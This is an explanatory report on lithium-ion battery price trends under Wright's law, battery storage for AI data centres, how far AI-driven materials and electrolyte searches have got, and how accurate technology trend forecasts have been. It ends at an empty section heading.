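A price can fall steadily over time because time itself matters, or because manufacturers keep making more of the product. Wright's law, named after an early study of aircraft costs, relates price to cumulative production, the total quantity ever made:

P(x) = P₁ × (x / x₁)^a

Here P₁ is the price when cumulative production is x₁, and a is a negative number that measures how quickly the price falls. The learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls with each doubling of x, is 1 − 2^a. Ziegler and Trancik found a learning rate of 20.4% for all types of lithium-ion cell, measuring production by the number of cells sold. This makes a about −0.33.

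Suppose a cell costs $78 per kWh. Once manufacturers have made as many cells again as they had ever made before, it costs

78 × 2^(−0.33) ≈ 78 × 0.796 ≈ $62.

Another doubling brings the price to $49 but requires twice as many cells as the previous one. At this learning rate, the fall from $9,200 to $78 takes about 21 doublings, or a two-millionfold increase in cumulative production.

Under Wright's law, if cumulative production grows by a fraction g each year, the price changes by a factor of (1 + g)^a each year, so it falls exponentially over time. A price decline of 13.1% a year requires production to grow by about 53% a year. Growth that fast is easier for a new industry than for a large one.

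Bird (2026), who writes for the research firm Benchmark, reports that battery demand passed 1 terawatt-hour (a billion kWh) in the first seven months of 2026, as much as in all of 2023. If that pace holds for the rest of the year, annual demand will have grown by about 20% a year since 2023. The true growth is probably a little higher, since a seven-month total misses any pickup in sales late in the year. If demand keeps growing at about 20% a year, cumulative production will eventually grow at that rate too, and prices will fall by only 5% to 6% a year with the same learning rate.

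### Sivaram's objection

Varun Sivaram rejects the comparison with Moore's law in a Council on Foreign Relations article. He accepts that batteries are getting cheaper, but argues that people who call this a Moore's law get the causes wrong and then expect too much of the trend.

Sivaram argues that engineers met Moore's forecast by redesigning the transistor for each generation, while solar panels and batteries "basically look the same decade after decade". An industry that follows an experience curve can't set its targets by date unless it can also forecast its production. He acknowledges that a law based on time and one based on production give the same result while production grows exponentially, but points out that chip production stopped growing exponentially around the end of the 1990s, yet transistors kept shrinking, faster than the experience curve implied.

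Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, investigated why cell costs fell by comparing energy-dense cylindrical cells from the late 1990s with those from the early 2010s. For each period, they estimated the quantity and price of every material, the waste, and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each change had lowered the cost per kWh.

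| Cause | Share of the cost decline |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 54% |
| Economies of scale | about 30% |
| Learning by doing | 2% |
| Other, including changes in metal prices | 14% |

This contradicts Sivaram's claim that scale and experience, "instead of R&D advances", made batteries cheaper. Advances in chemistry and materials science accounted for over 90% of the part of the price decline due to research. Fitting more energy into each cell produced about 48% of the decline, because each cell stored more energy for the same casing, foil and factory time. Lower costs therefore came largely from the same advances that improved performance.

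The exact shares depend on judgement. Ziegler and colleagues split the fall in cathode material prices equally among research, scale and other causes, because they couldn't separate them. They also counted as learning by doing only the improvements that came from running a commercial factory. Research remained the largest cause in nearly all the other splits they tried, but their data end in 2015, before factories for car batteries reached their present size. For solar panels, scale later overtook research as the main cause, and the same may have happened with batteries.

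In Ziegler and Trancik's data, battery prices correlate about equally well with time, cumulative production and cumulative patent filings, because all three rose together. A good fit to Wright's law, which relates price to cumulative production, therefore doesn't prove that production caused the decline.

Sivaram is right about the mechanism in one respect. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor automatically made it faster and reduced its energy use, but no such rule makes a battery cheaper. Battery prices have still fallen exponentially for over three decades, so they follow "Moore's law" if the term means only a long and regular exponential trend, but not if it means that one physical change improves everything at once.

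### The cost of materials

Wright's law has no lower limit, so it eventually predicts a battery that costs less than its ingredients. A more realistic version applies the learning rate only to the part of the price above the cost of materials. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives the average price of an LFP cell as $58 per kWh. If, for illustration, $30 of that were raw materials whose cost never fell, one doubling of production would lower the cell's price by 10% instead of 20%. After three doublings the cell would cost $44 per kWh, compared with $29 under Wright's law.

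A new chemistry can lower this floor. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, a gram of cathode material cost 8.7 cents in the late 1990s and stored 0.139 ampere-hours. By the early 2010s it cost 4.0 cents and stored 0.180. At 3.6 volts, the cost of cathode material for one kWh therefore fell from about $174 to $62. A whole LFP cell now costs less than $62 per kWh. Sodium-ion cells, which replace lithium with the much more abundant sodium, might lower the floor again, but they still cost $80 per kWh in China.

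Raw material costs caused the price increase in 2022 and contributed to the one in 2026. Chinese demand for grid storage also exceeded expectations in 2026, which left LFP cells in short supply. *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) describes a wave of increases in September. Prices also rose because China cut its tax rebates on battery exports and introduced a consumption tax, and because the United States put tariffs on imports.

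| Battery packs in 2026 | Price per kWh | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World average | $117 | +5% |
| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| China | $88 | +2% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |

The average is higher than the prices for cars and storage because it includes more expensive packs, such as those for buses and commercial vehicles, which cost $207 outside China, according to Kothari.

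Stationary batteries had the largest price increase but are still the cheapest kind. Ziegler and Trancik suggested that batteries designed without tight limits on weight and volume might get cheaper faster. The low price of LFP, which stores less energy per kilogram than nickel-rich cathodes, fits that suggestion.

Evelina Stoikou, who leads battery supply chain research at BloombergNEF, told Kothari that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the near term but usually don't change their course over five or ten years. She expects prices to fall more gradually than before. BloombergNEF forecasts a price of $112 for 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Baterie ve světě zdražily o pět procent*.

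### Smoothing the power swings of AI training

Data centres use storage for jobs that last from a fraction of a second to many hours. The shortest job is smoothing the swings in power demand that AI training causes. To train a large model, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) each compute part of a step, pause to exchange results, and start again together. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by 80% almost instantly when the GPU pauses.

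*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates how much a training cluster's demand on the grid swings. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. Power supplies lose a tenth of the electricity, so each GPU's demand on the grid swings by 600 / 0.9 = 667 watts. With 100,000 GPUs in step, the total swings by 66.7 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Measured swings repeat from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

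The timing of the fluctuations in demand matters as much as their size. In a large grid, the generators of one region naturally oscillate against those of another between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Training steps that last 1 to 10 seconds repeat at the same rate, so the data centre can reinforce these oscillations. If the GPUs compute for 80% of each step, the part of the demand that repeats once per step has an amplitude of about 25 MW. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, warn that such fluctuations can also put mechanical stress on generators. These calculations rest mostly on simplified load patterns. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), which models three such patterns, notes the absence of real-world data on how much a whole data centre's demand fluctuates.

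Flattening these swings takes little energy. In a ten-second step, for example, the GPUs might compute for eight seconds and pause for two. To keep the grid's supply constant, a store has to absorb 53 MW during the pause and return 13 MW while the GPUs compute. It absorbs about 107 megajoules per pause, or 30 kWh, which is less than an electric car's battery holds.

But a 30 kWh battery can't absorb 53 MW, since it would have to fill in two seconds, and do so 8,640 times a day. Even a 100 megawatt-hour (MWh) battery that did all the smoothing would go through the equivalent of 2.6 full cycles a day.

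Capacitors suit this job better because they charge quickly and tolerate many cycles. Their specific energy is low, about a hundredth of a battery's in Koh and Magee's data, but that doesn't matter here because 30 kWh shared among 100,000 GPUs is only 0.3 Wh each, or roughly 150 grams of capacitor at 2 Wh/kg. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes connecting both a battery and a supercapacitor next to the data centre to handle the repeated swings and the larger ramps when training starts or stops. Mohammadi and colleagues note that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system already includes storage that smooths power close to the chip.

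Software can do the same job without any storage. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that gives the GPUs meaningless calculations during the pauses, so that their power never drops. On a large training cluster it removed the pulses completely, but it wastes electricity. If the 100,000 GPUs in the example above stayed at full power through every pause, they would waste an average of 13 MW, most of which storage would save.

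### Backup power and grid faults

Data centres had batteries long before AI. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) combines a battery with converters that connect it to the building's wiring. When the grid fails, the UPS takes over within 20 milliseconds and carries the load until generators start, which takes seconds in a traditional data centre. The generators can then run for hours. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that a typical UPS stores only enough energy for minutes, so it suits neither repeatedly smoothing the load nor covering long outages. Those jobs need a separate, larger battery.

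Backup batteries can make a grid fault worse. Many data centres switch to their own supply after even a slight disturbance, which protects the computers but suddenly removes their demand from the grid. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a transmission line fault in Virginia after which several data centres switched over and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, as much as fifteen 100 MW sites use. Generation then exceeded demand, the grid's frequency and voltage moved away from normal, and operators had to intervene.

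A data centre could avoid this by staying connected during the fault, using its batteries to support the computers while the voltage is low, and then returning the load to the grid gradually. Mohammadi and colleagues review UPS systems that can also help the grid by changing how much power they draw or supply within 0.5 to 10 seconds when the grid's frequency shifts. The building often already has the battery for this, but it also needs better converters and controls, and an owner who will accept some extra wear on equipment bought for emergencies.

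### Four hours and four days

Running a 100 MW site on batteries for four hours takes 400 MWh. At the average of $89 per kWh for stationary packs, the batteries would cost $36 million. A complete system costs much more because it also includes cooling, controls and an inverter to turn the battery's direct current into alternating current. Joule Post puts a Tesla Megapack 3, which includes all of these, at about $278 per kWh before installation.

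The comparison with the chips needs a few assumptions. Mohammadi and colleagues say that computing uses half of an AI data centre's electricity, which leaves 50 MW for this site's GPUs. The 100 MW-scale cluster with the smoothing software initially allowed 960 watts per GPU. At that rate, 50 MW supplies about 52,000 GPUs. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, they would cost $1.56 billion, excluding the building and the network.

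| How long the battery carries 100 MW | Energy | Packs at $89 per kWh | Complete units at $278 per kWh | Complete units as a share of GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8.3 MWh | $0.7 million | $2.3 million | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 400 MWh | $36 million | $111 million | 7% |
| 16 hours | 1,600 MWh | $142 million | $445 million | 29% |
| 4 days | 9,600 MWh | $854 million | $2.7 billion | 171% |

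The figure in the first row is too low, because a battery that empties in five minutes still needs inverters for the full 100 MW. The other rows leave out installation and the spare capacity that makes up for ageing.

Four hours of storage adds little to the cost of a site full of GPUs, but four days of storage costs more than the GPUs. A four-day battery is also used much less often, which raises the cost of each kWh it delivers. A four-hour battery that cycles every day for ten years delivers its capacity 3,650 times, so its purchase price comes to about 8 cents per kWh delivered. A four-day battery that empties five times a year delivers its capacity only 50 times in ten years, at $5.60 per kWh.

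For the four-day system to cost as little as the four-hour one does now, its price would have to fall by a factor of 24. That would take 23 years if the whole system got cheaper as fast as cells did in the past, at 13.1% a year. It will probably get cheaper more slowly than that. Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects storage to become perhaps 25% cheaper by 2035, or about 3% a year.

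One reason to expect slower declines is that packs make up less than a third of the Megapack's price. If packs became 20.4% cheaper, the Megapack would cost only 6.5% less. Sivaram made the same point about rooftop solar in 2015, when an installation cost more than four times as much as its panels.

At 150 Wh/kg, the cells for 400 MWh weigh about 2,700 tonnes, but doubling their specific energy would save only some land and transport.

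### Getting connected sooner

A grid has to meet demand in its busiest hours, so it may have room for a new data centre on most days but not on the hottest summer afternoons. A data centre that agrees to draw less power in those hours needs fewer new power plants and lines before it can open. It can do this by pausing some of its computing or by running on batteries.

Suppose the grid can fully supply a 100 MW site except for four hours a day, when it can spare only 80 MW. A battery has to provide 20 MW for those four hours, or 80 MWh, which costs about $22 million at the Megapack's price. If the battery returns 90% of the energy put into it, recharging takes 89 MWh. Spreading that over the other 20 hours raises the site's demand to 104 MW. The battery therefore cuts the site's demand on the grid by 20% during the four hours but slightly raises its total consumption.

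This can be a good bargain because idle GPUs are expensive. The illustrative $1.56 billion, spread over five years, comes to about $850,000 a day. If the GPUs would otherwise sit waiting for a connection, the battery pays for itself if it lets the data centre open 26 days earlier. This calculation doesn't hold if the operator can delay buying the GPUs or use them elsewhere in the meantime.

Smoothing can also help a project get permission to connect to the grid. According to *EasyRider*, some data centre projects have recently been refused a connection because training can destabilise the grid. It proposes a power supply for each rack of computers that makes sudden swings in power use appear gradual to the grid.

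### What batteries can't supply

Batteries help when the grid has enough energy over the day but not at the times it is needed. They generate no electricity and lose some of what they store, so they can't make up for a regional shortage of power plants, or for power lines that can't carry enough energy even at night.

To run a 100 MW site on solar power alone, with eight hours of direct supply and sixteen from a battery, the panels must produce about 2,600 MWh a day, including losses. If they average a quarter of their rated output, the site needs 430 MW of panels. The 1,600 MWh battery powers the site overnight but is empty by morning, and on a cloudy day the panels produce little to recharge it. The site then needs the grid, a generator, or a much larger battery and more panels.

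Some operators therefore turn to gas. Semafor reports that efficient gas turbines reached a record price in the United States as power companies tried to meet demand from data centres, while the price of storage fell by more than a quarter in 2025. These price changes favour batteries for any job that lasts a few hours. To cover a week without wind or sun, a turbine only needs more fuel, but a battery needs more cells for every extra hour.

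## Whether AI research could speed up battery progress

The energy that durable cells store per kilogram has grown by 3% to 4% a year while people did nearly all the research. AI could add far more researchers, and faster ones. How much that would help depends on how much of the work is thinking. To bring a new battery to market, someone has to propose a material, predict its properties, make it, build cells with it, charge and discharge them until they wear out, and set up a factory. So far, AI has sped up the early steps much more than the late ones.

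### Candidate materials by the million

Quantum-mechanical calculations can estimate whether a crystal would be stable, what voltage it would give and how easily lithium ions would move through it. These calculations are slow, so researchers train machine-learning models on the results and use the models to sort through many more crystals. *MatOS* (2026) describes an AI agent system that searched 30,364,908 crystal structures for solid electrolytes. The system filtered them for ion transport, electrical insulation, chemical stability and mechanical properties, which left 97.

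A similar search, described in *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), narrowed 700,000 lithium-containing crystals to about 130 candidates. But the model it used systematically underestimated the energy barrier an ion must cross to move from one site to the next. Conductivity falls exponentially as this barrier rises, so at room temperature an underestimate of 0.1 electronvolts makes a material look nearly 50 times as conductive as it is.

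Electrode searches produce similar lists. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Solid-State Batteries for Material Screening and Performance Evaluation* cites one that narrowed nearly 13,000 compounds to over 80 promising cathodes, and another that yielded 5,000 candidate electrode materials for sodium and potassium batteries. At the New Jersey Institute of Technology, Dibakar Datta's team used generative AI to design five porous oxides for batteries that use metals such as magnesium or zinc instead of lithium. Many materials that look stable in a simulation don't form in the laboratory, so SciTechDaily's *AI Just Found the Future of Batteries, And It's Not Lithium* goes too far in saying that simulations confirmed that chemists could make these oxides.

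In one AI-assisted search, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory narrowed 32 million candidate materials to 23 in 80 hours, then built and tested a small battery with a material they had found (Science News, *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*).

### Making the predicted materials

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes and heats powders, then measures how the products scatter X-rays. Software uses the measurements to check whether the robots have made the intended compound, and changes the recipe if they haven't. In 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

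In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. The predictions assumed that each element has its own sites in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share sites at random. A-Lab took its targets from a database that contained no such disordered compounds, so a known disordered material could be mistaken for a new ordered one.

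Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who developed A-Lab, later checked the X-ray patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Their count includes partly disordered versions of the targets. A-Lab can therefore make about two target compounds a day with little supervision, which is useful, but the 2023 experiment doesn't show that it can discover new ones at that pace.

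A test at the University of Florida suggests that the predictions are also unreliable. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues picked 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, and melted the ingredients for each together in an electric arc (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). Only six formed a predicted structure, and three of those were compounds nobody had reported before. In ten other samples the elements shared sites at random, and eleven separated into several materials. Most of the 34 compounds were metallic, so these results may not apply to batteries. If the rate of three new compounds in 34 did apply, about nine of the 97 solid electrolytes from the search of 30 million crystals would be real new compounds.

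Success also depends on how well chemists understand a family of materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in one well-studied family, and another group that made none of 15 predicted sulphides and selenides. The second result is discouraging for batteries, since several leading solid electrolytes are sulphides.

Longer lists of candidate materials add little until laboratories can make and test more of them. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predicted materials already outnumber those that chemists make by orders of magnitude, and automated synthesis has not greatly changed the overall rate of discovery. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes its A-Lab as one of only a few places where a computer can control the kind of powder synthesis done there.

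### Electrolytes that reached a working cell

AI has got further with liquid electrolytes, because a robot can mix them from known ingredients. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes Clio, a robotic system at the University of Michigan that prepares mixtures and measures their conductivity, density and viscosity. These properties don't show how long a cell will last. The robot in *ALBATROSS* (2025) can also assemble and test up to 48 coin cells, which are button-sized test cells, without human help.

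In *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery* (2026), Hong, Wang and colleagues searched for electrolytes that make lithium-metal cells last longer. They started with 720 recipes made from four salts, six solvents and three additives. Testing each recipe five times would have taken 3,600 cells. Instead, they used active learning, in which a model selects the next experiments by balancing recipes that look good against recipes whose results are uncertain. The first, random batch of cells lasted 41.9 cycles on average. After three more batches, which brought the total to 128 cells, the average was 125.1. They then used the model to pick five recipes from 5,400 more complex ones without any new experiments, and cells made with four of them lasted an average of 200.6 cycles.

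Those cells had lithium metal on both sides, so they tested only how well an electrolyte suits the anode. The team then built full cells with a nickel-rich cathode. One round of learning raised the average capacity left after 100 cycles from 58.2% to 84.0%. Cells with the best recipe, which included a recently reported solvent, kept 83% of their capacity over 250 cycles. But these cells had about five times as much lithium as they needed, and their cathodes held only a quarter as much charge per square centimetre as the one in the Tsinghua cell, so the electrolyte has not yet been shown to work as well in a light cell.

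In *Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries* (2025), a University of Chicago team started with just 58 measurements, used a model to search a million possible electrolytes, and tested about ten in each of seven rounds. Four solvents performed about as well as the best known ones. The same laboratory's newer model designs whole mixtures, and several of these also matched the best existing electrolytes, according to the University of Chicago's *"ElectrolyteGPT" can generate new formulations for battery development*. Matching the best electrolytes with so few experiments is impressive, but it doesn't yet advance the field. Peiyuan Ma, a co-author of the solvent study, told Dailing, a writer for the university, that a commercial electrolyte must also meet other criteria, such as safety and cost.

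The table shows how far each of these searches got.

| Search | Candidates | Selected | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid electrolytes, 2026 | 30.4 million | 97 | Candidate list |
| Solid electrolytes with lithium | 700,000 | about 130 | Candidate list |
| Porous oxides for magnesium or zinc | thousands | 5 | Simulation |
| Microsoft and Pacific Northwest | 32 million | 23 | Small test battery |
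| Chicago solvents, 2025 | 1 million | 4 | Small cells, equal to the best known |
| Lithium-metal electrolytes, 2026 | 720, later over 5,000 | a few | Small full cells, 83% after 250 cycles |

### Why testing takes so long

A charge-discharge cycle takes about six hours, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Smarter AI is supercharging battery innovation*. A test of 1,000 cycles therefore takes 250 days, however fast the researcher thinks. The cells that store the most energy take even longer. Beihang University's 603 Wh/kg cell needed about 20 hours per cycle, so 1,000 cycles would take more than two years.

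Better cells also slow down the search for the next improvement because they take longer to fail in testing. In Hong and colleagues' first experiments, each cycle took eight hours, so an average cell in the random batch failed after 14 days. By the last batch, the average had risen to 42 days.

Parallel testing lets a laboratory compare more designs in the same time. With the 32 test channels Hong and colleagues had, running 3,600 cells for 1,000 six-hour cycles each would take 77 years. With 3,600 channels it would take 250 days, but more channels would not shorten it further because each cell needs that long to complete its cycles. Parallel tests are more helpful for finding rare faults. If 3,000 cells run without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.

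Engineers can also make cells age faster. If charging and discharging take one hour each instead of three, 1,000 cycles take 83 days instead of 250. But fast cycling causes damage that slow cycling would not, and cells with thick electrodes can't charge and discharge that fast. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that age a battery even when it isn't in use. If such a reaction has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole (an illustrative value), it runs about 3.5 times as fast at 45 °C as at 25 °C, so ten years of storage aging would take a little under three. But different reactions speed up by different amounts, so a hot cell may fail for a different reason than one at room temperature.

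Predicting battery life early could save the most time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 large pouch cells of eight types, including some with silicon anodes. The model used the first 50 cycles of about half of the cells to predict how long all of them would last before losing 10% of their capacity, with an average error of 7.2%. The team, which included engineers from the battery maker Farasis, estimates that the method would cut testing time from 1,333 days to 33.

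A prediction with a 7% error is accurate enough to reject a cell that will last only 300 cycles, but not to replace the final test before a product goes on sale. The model predicted the life of untested cells using only how they would be charged and discharged, and it had been trained on data from other cells of the same types, so the result doesn't show that AI can predict the life of a new design before anyone builds it. The study covered lithium-ion cells, and a lithium-metal cell that suddenly runs out of electrolyte might give less warning.

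Some methods shorten battery measurements but not the ageing between them. *Lie Generator Networks Extract EIS-Grade Battery Diagnostics from Pulse Relaxation Data* (2026) predicts how long cells will last from how their voltage settles after short pulses of current. Seven checks, made as the cells aged, took under five minutes in total, compared with 42 hours for conventional capacity tests, and the prediction error was about the same, at 9%.

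Suppose one round of battery development takes 90 days for design and analysis, 60 days for making the materials and cells, and 250 days for cycling. The table shows what each improvement would do.

| Method | Design (days) | Making (days) | Cycling (days) | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and full tests | 90 | 60 | 250 | 9 |
| AI that designs instantly | 0 | 60 | 250 | 12 |
| The same, with prediction from 50 cycles | 0 | 60 | 12.5 | 50 |
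| The same, with robots that build cells in 10 days | 0 | 10 | 12.5 | 162 |

Instant thinking alone makes development only 1.3 times as fast. With early prediction it becomes 5.5 times as fast, and with robots about 18 times. These estimates are probably too high, because laboratories already drop bad cells early and start new designs before old tests finish. The table also assumes that predictions remain accurate for new chemistries, for which a model has the least data.

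### From a coin cell to a factory

A good coin cell is little evidence that a factory can make millions of large cells. At 3.5 milliampere-hours per square centimetre and 3.65 volts, the cathodes of a 50 kWh car battery cover about 390 square metres. A coin cell's electrode covers perhaps 1.5 square centimetres. If a coating process leaves one dangerous flaw in every 100 square metres, each car battery would have about four flaws, while a laboratory would have to make over 600,000 coin cells to expect to see one.

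Large cells can also age differently from small ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, most of the small cells lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, while most of the large ones eventually began to lose it faster.

AI can help with manufacturing too. Xiao Cui, a doctoral student, studied how a battery's first charge affects its later performance. In the DOE Office of Science's *Harnessing Machine Learning to Accelerate Battery Design*, she said that machine learning had cut the analysis of the many cycling settings from years to months. But even with a perfect recipe for a solid-state cell, manufacturers would still have to order machines, install them and run them until few cells come out faulty. They would also need suppliers for any new material.

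### Two views of how fast AI will change industry

Some forecasters expect AI to overcome such delays. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, and robots then build factories that make more robots. They consider a case for an economy that doubles every week, with natural resources as a limit. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI-directed human labour alone could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

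Sceptics think that experiments and machines will determine how fast batteries improve. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that such forecasts assume a superintelligent AI could "solve robotics" but don't specify what it would have to solve. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that materials research lacks experimental data. Its author knew of no new material that had come from the hundreds of thousands Google DeepMind predicted in 2023.

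If AI compressed 20 years of progress at 4% a year into five, the specific energy of an ordinary good cell would grow by 17% a year, from 250 to about 550 Wh/kg. Laboratory cells already store more than 550 Wh/kg, so the main task would be to make them last. If the sceptics are right and growth stays near 4%, it would reach only about 300 Wh/kg in five years.

An industrial explosion would affect prices more directly. If the total number of batteries ever made grew tenfold, prices would fall by 53% at the learning rate of 20.4%, from $117 to about $55 per kWh, provided that raw materials also became cheaper. Battery supply would not limit the first robot factories. At the pace of early 2026, the world uses about 1.7 billion kWh of batteries a year, and ten million robots with 2 kWh each would need about 1% of that.

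Few of the materials AI has proposed have become working battery cells, so the evidence so far favours the sceptics on materials. It supports them less on testing, where a good prediction can replace months of charging and discharging cells. AI could plausibly make laboratory work on batteries several times as fast, but the effect on products will be smaller unless factories also speed up.

### The ceiling stays where it is

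Faster research can bring products closer to the energy limit of a chemistry, but it can't raise that limit. Today's best cells store 450 Wh/kg, and the limit for a nickel-rich cathode with lithium metal is 720 Wh/kg. Reaching it would take 12 years at 4% annual improvement, or three years at 17%. Compressing 30 years of progress into five would take an ordinary cell to about 810 Wh/kg, which is above that limit, so AI would also have to make a different chemistry work, such as a lithium-rich cathode or sulphur.

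Storing the energy as fuel is another way around the ceiling. A fuel cell makes electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen from the air. A kilogram of hydrogen holds about 33 kWh, and a fuel cell turns roughly half of that into electricity. The 1,200-watt humanoid needs 9.6 kWh for an eight-hour shift, or about 0.6 kg of hydrogen. If hydrogen makes up 5% of a full tank's weight, the tank weighs 12 kg, and a fuel cell that delivers 300 watts per kilogram adds 4 kg, for a total of 16 kg. A battery pack with the same energy would weigh 46 kg at 210 Wh/kg, before counting the extra power needed to carry it.

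A hydrogen fuel cell would give off about as much heat as electricity, and the robot would still need a small battery for sudden movements. It would also need a heavy, high-pressure tank, which could be dangerous in a fall. Making hydrogen from electricity and turning it back returns only about a third of the energy, compared with about 90% for a battery. A petrol generator avoids the heavy tank, but its noise and exhaust make it unsuitable indoors. Warehouse operators who can swap a robot's battery in 30 seconds have little reason to accept these drawbacks, though the operator of a long-range drone might.

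## Forecasting AI hardware that runs on stored energy

A forecaster first checks whether a machine carries its own energy, then finds the quantity that limits it (mass, volume, power, heat or price), extends that quantity's own trend, and caps the result at the physical limit.

### Finding the limit

A forecaster can find what limits a machine by doubling one quantity in a calculation and checking whether the machine does more. Doubling a battery's energy per kilogram doubles a drone's flight time, but it hardly helps a data centre's storage and doesn't speed up a phone slowed by heat.

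| Machine | Carries its energy? | Main limits | Trend to extend | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone running a language model | Yes | Volume and heat | Wh/L, up about 5% a year; operations per joule, up 11% to 24% | 42 °C at the back of the case |
| Drone | Yes | Mass | Wh/kg, up about 5% a year if short-lived cells will do | Maximum Wh/kg of the chemistry |
| Humanoid away from chargers | Yes | Mass, volume and movement power | Wh/kg, up 3% to 4% a year | 720 Wh/kg with a nickel-rich cathode |
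| Humanoid that swaps packs | Between swaps | Price and a shared pack design | Price per kWh of packs | Cost of raw materials |
| Data-centre storage | No | Price | Price per kWh of whole systems, down about 3% a year | Cost of materials and electronics |

The limit can change with how a machine is used. The table lists the same humanoid model twice, because a robot that can swap its battery pack in 30 seconds doesn't need a long run time.

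Price and weight need separate forecasts, even for the same battery. *A Dynamic Strategic Plan for the Transition to a Clean Bus Fleet* (2024) uses two scenarios for electric buses in Istanbul. In the faster one, which has a 46% probability, energy density grows by about 5.5% a year while the price per kilowatt-hour falls by 19% a year. A planner who used one rate for both would badly misjudge either the buses' range or their cost.

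### How well trends predict

Researchers test trend forecasts by hindcasting. They make a forecast using only the data available in some past year, then compare it with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. Wright's law predicted costs best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but gave large, erratic errors when used to predict.

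Nagy and colleagues measured each error as a power of ten and took its square root. This root error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 for every year of the forecast. With the middle of both ranges, the root error after ten years is

0.175 + 10 × 0.026 = 0.435.

A ten-year forecast is typically off by 0.19 on a log10 scale, which is a factor of about 1.5. A twenty-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 3. If the forecast is $60 per kWh in ten years, an actual price of $40 or $90 would be a typical error.

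Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be for a particular technology. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so a good or bad year shifts all later years too. If K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is about

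K² (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks with a longer record. Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they added a correction. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer data at that range.

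They also found that technologies that improve slowly are more predictable. K was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, or about 0.05 for a quantity that improves by 4% a year. With 27 years of data, like the lithium-ion record from 1991 to 2018, the corrected formula gives a typical ten-year error of 28%. At 4% a year, specific energy would grow by a factor of 1.48 in ten years, with about a two-in-three chance of falling between 1.15 and 1.9. That range corresponds to yearly growth of 1.4% to 6.6%.

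This range is only a rough guide. Farmer and Lafond tested costs, not energy per kilogram, and none of their technologies was a battery. They also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which to leave out.

### Time or production?

Moore's and Wright's laws gave similar results in these tests because cumulative production grew at a fairly steady rate for most products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found the same for 51 products. Cumulative battery production no longer grows that steadily.

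If Wright's law held, cumulative battery production grew by roughly 53% a year while prices fell by 13.1% a year. Demand now grows by about 20% a year. If prices kept falling by 13.1% a year from $117 per kWh in 2026, they would reach $29 in 2036. Under Wright's law, with production growing by 20% a year, they would reach $64. The $64 figure is more plausible if production drives the price, and BloombergNEF's forecast of $112 for 2027 is closer to that path. But Lafond and colleagues assumed in their tests that future production was known, and forecasters have to estimate it, which adds another error.

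### Trends against experts

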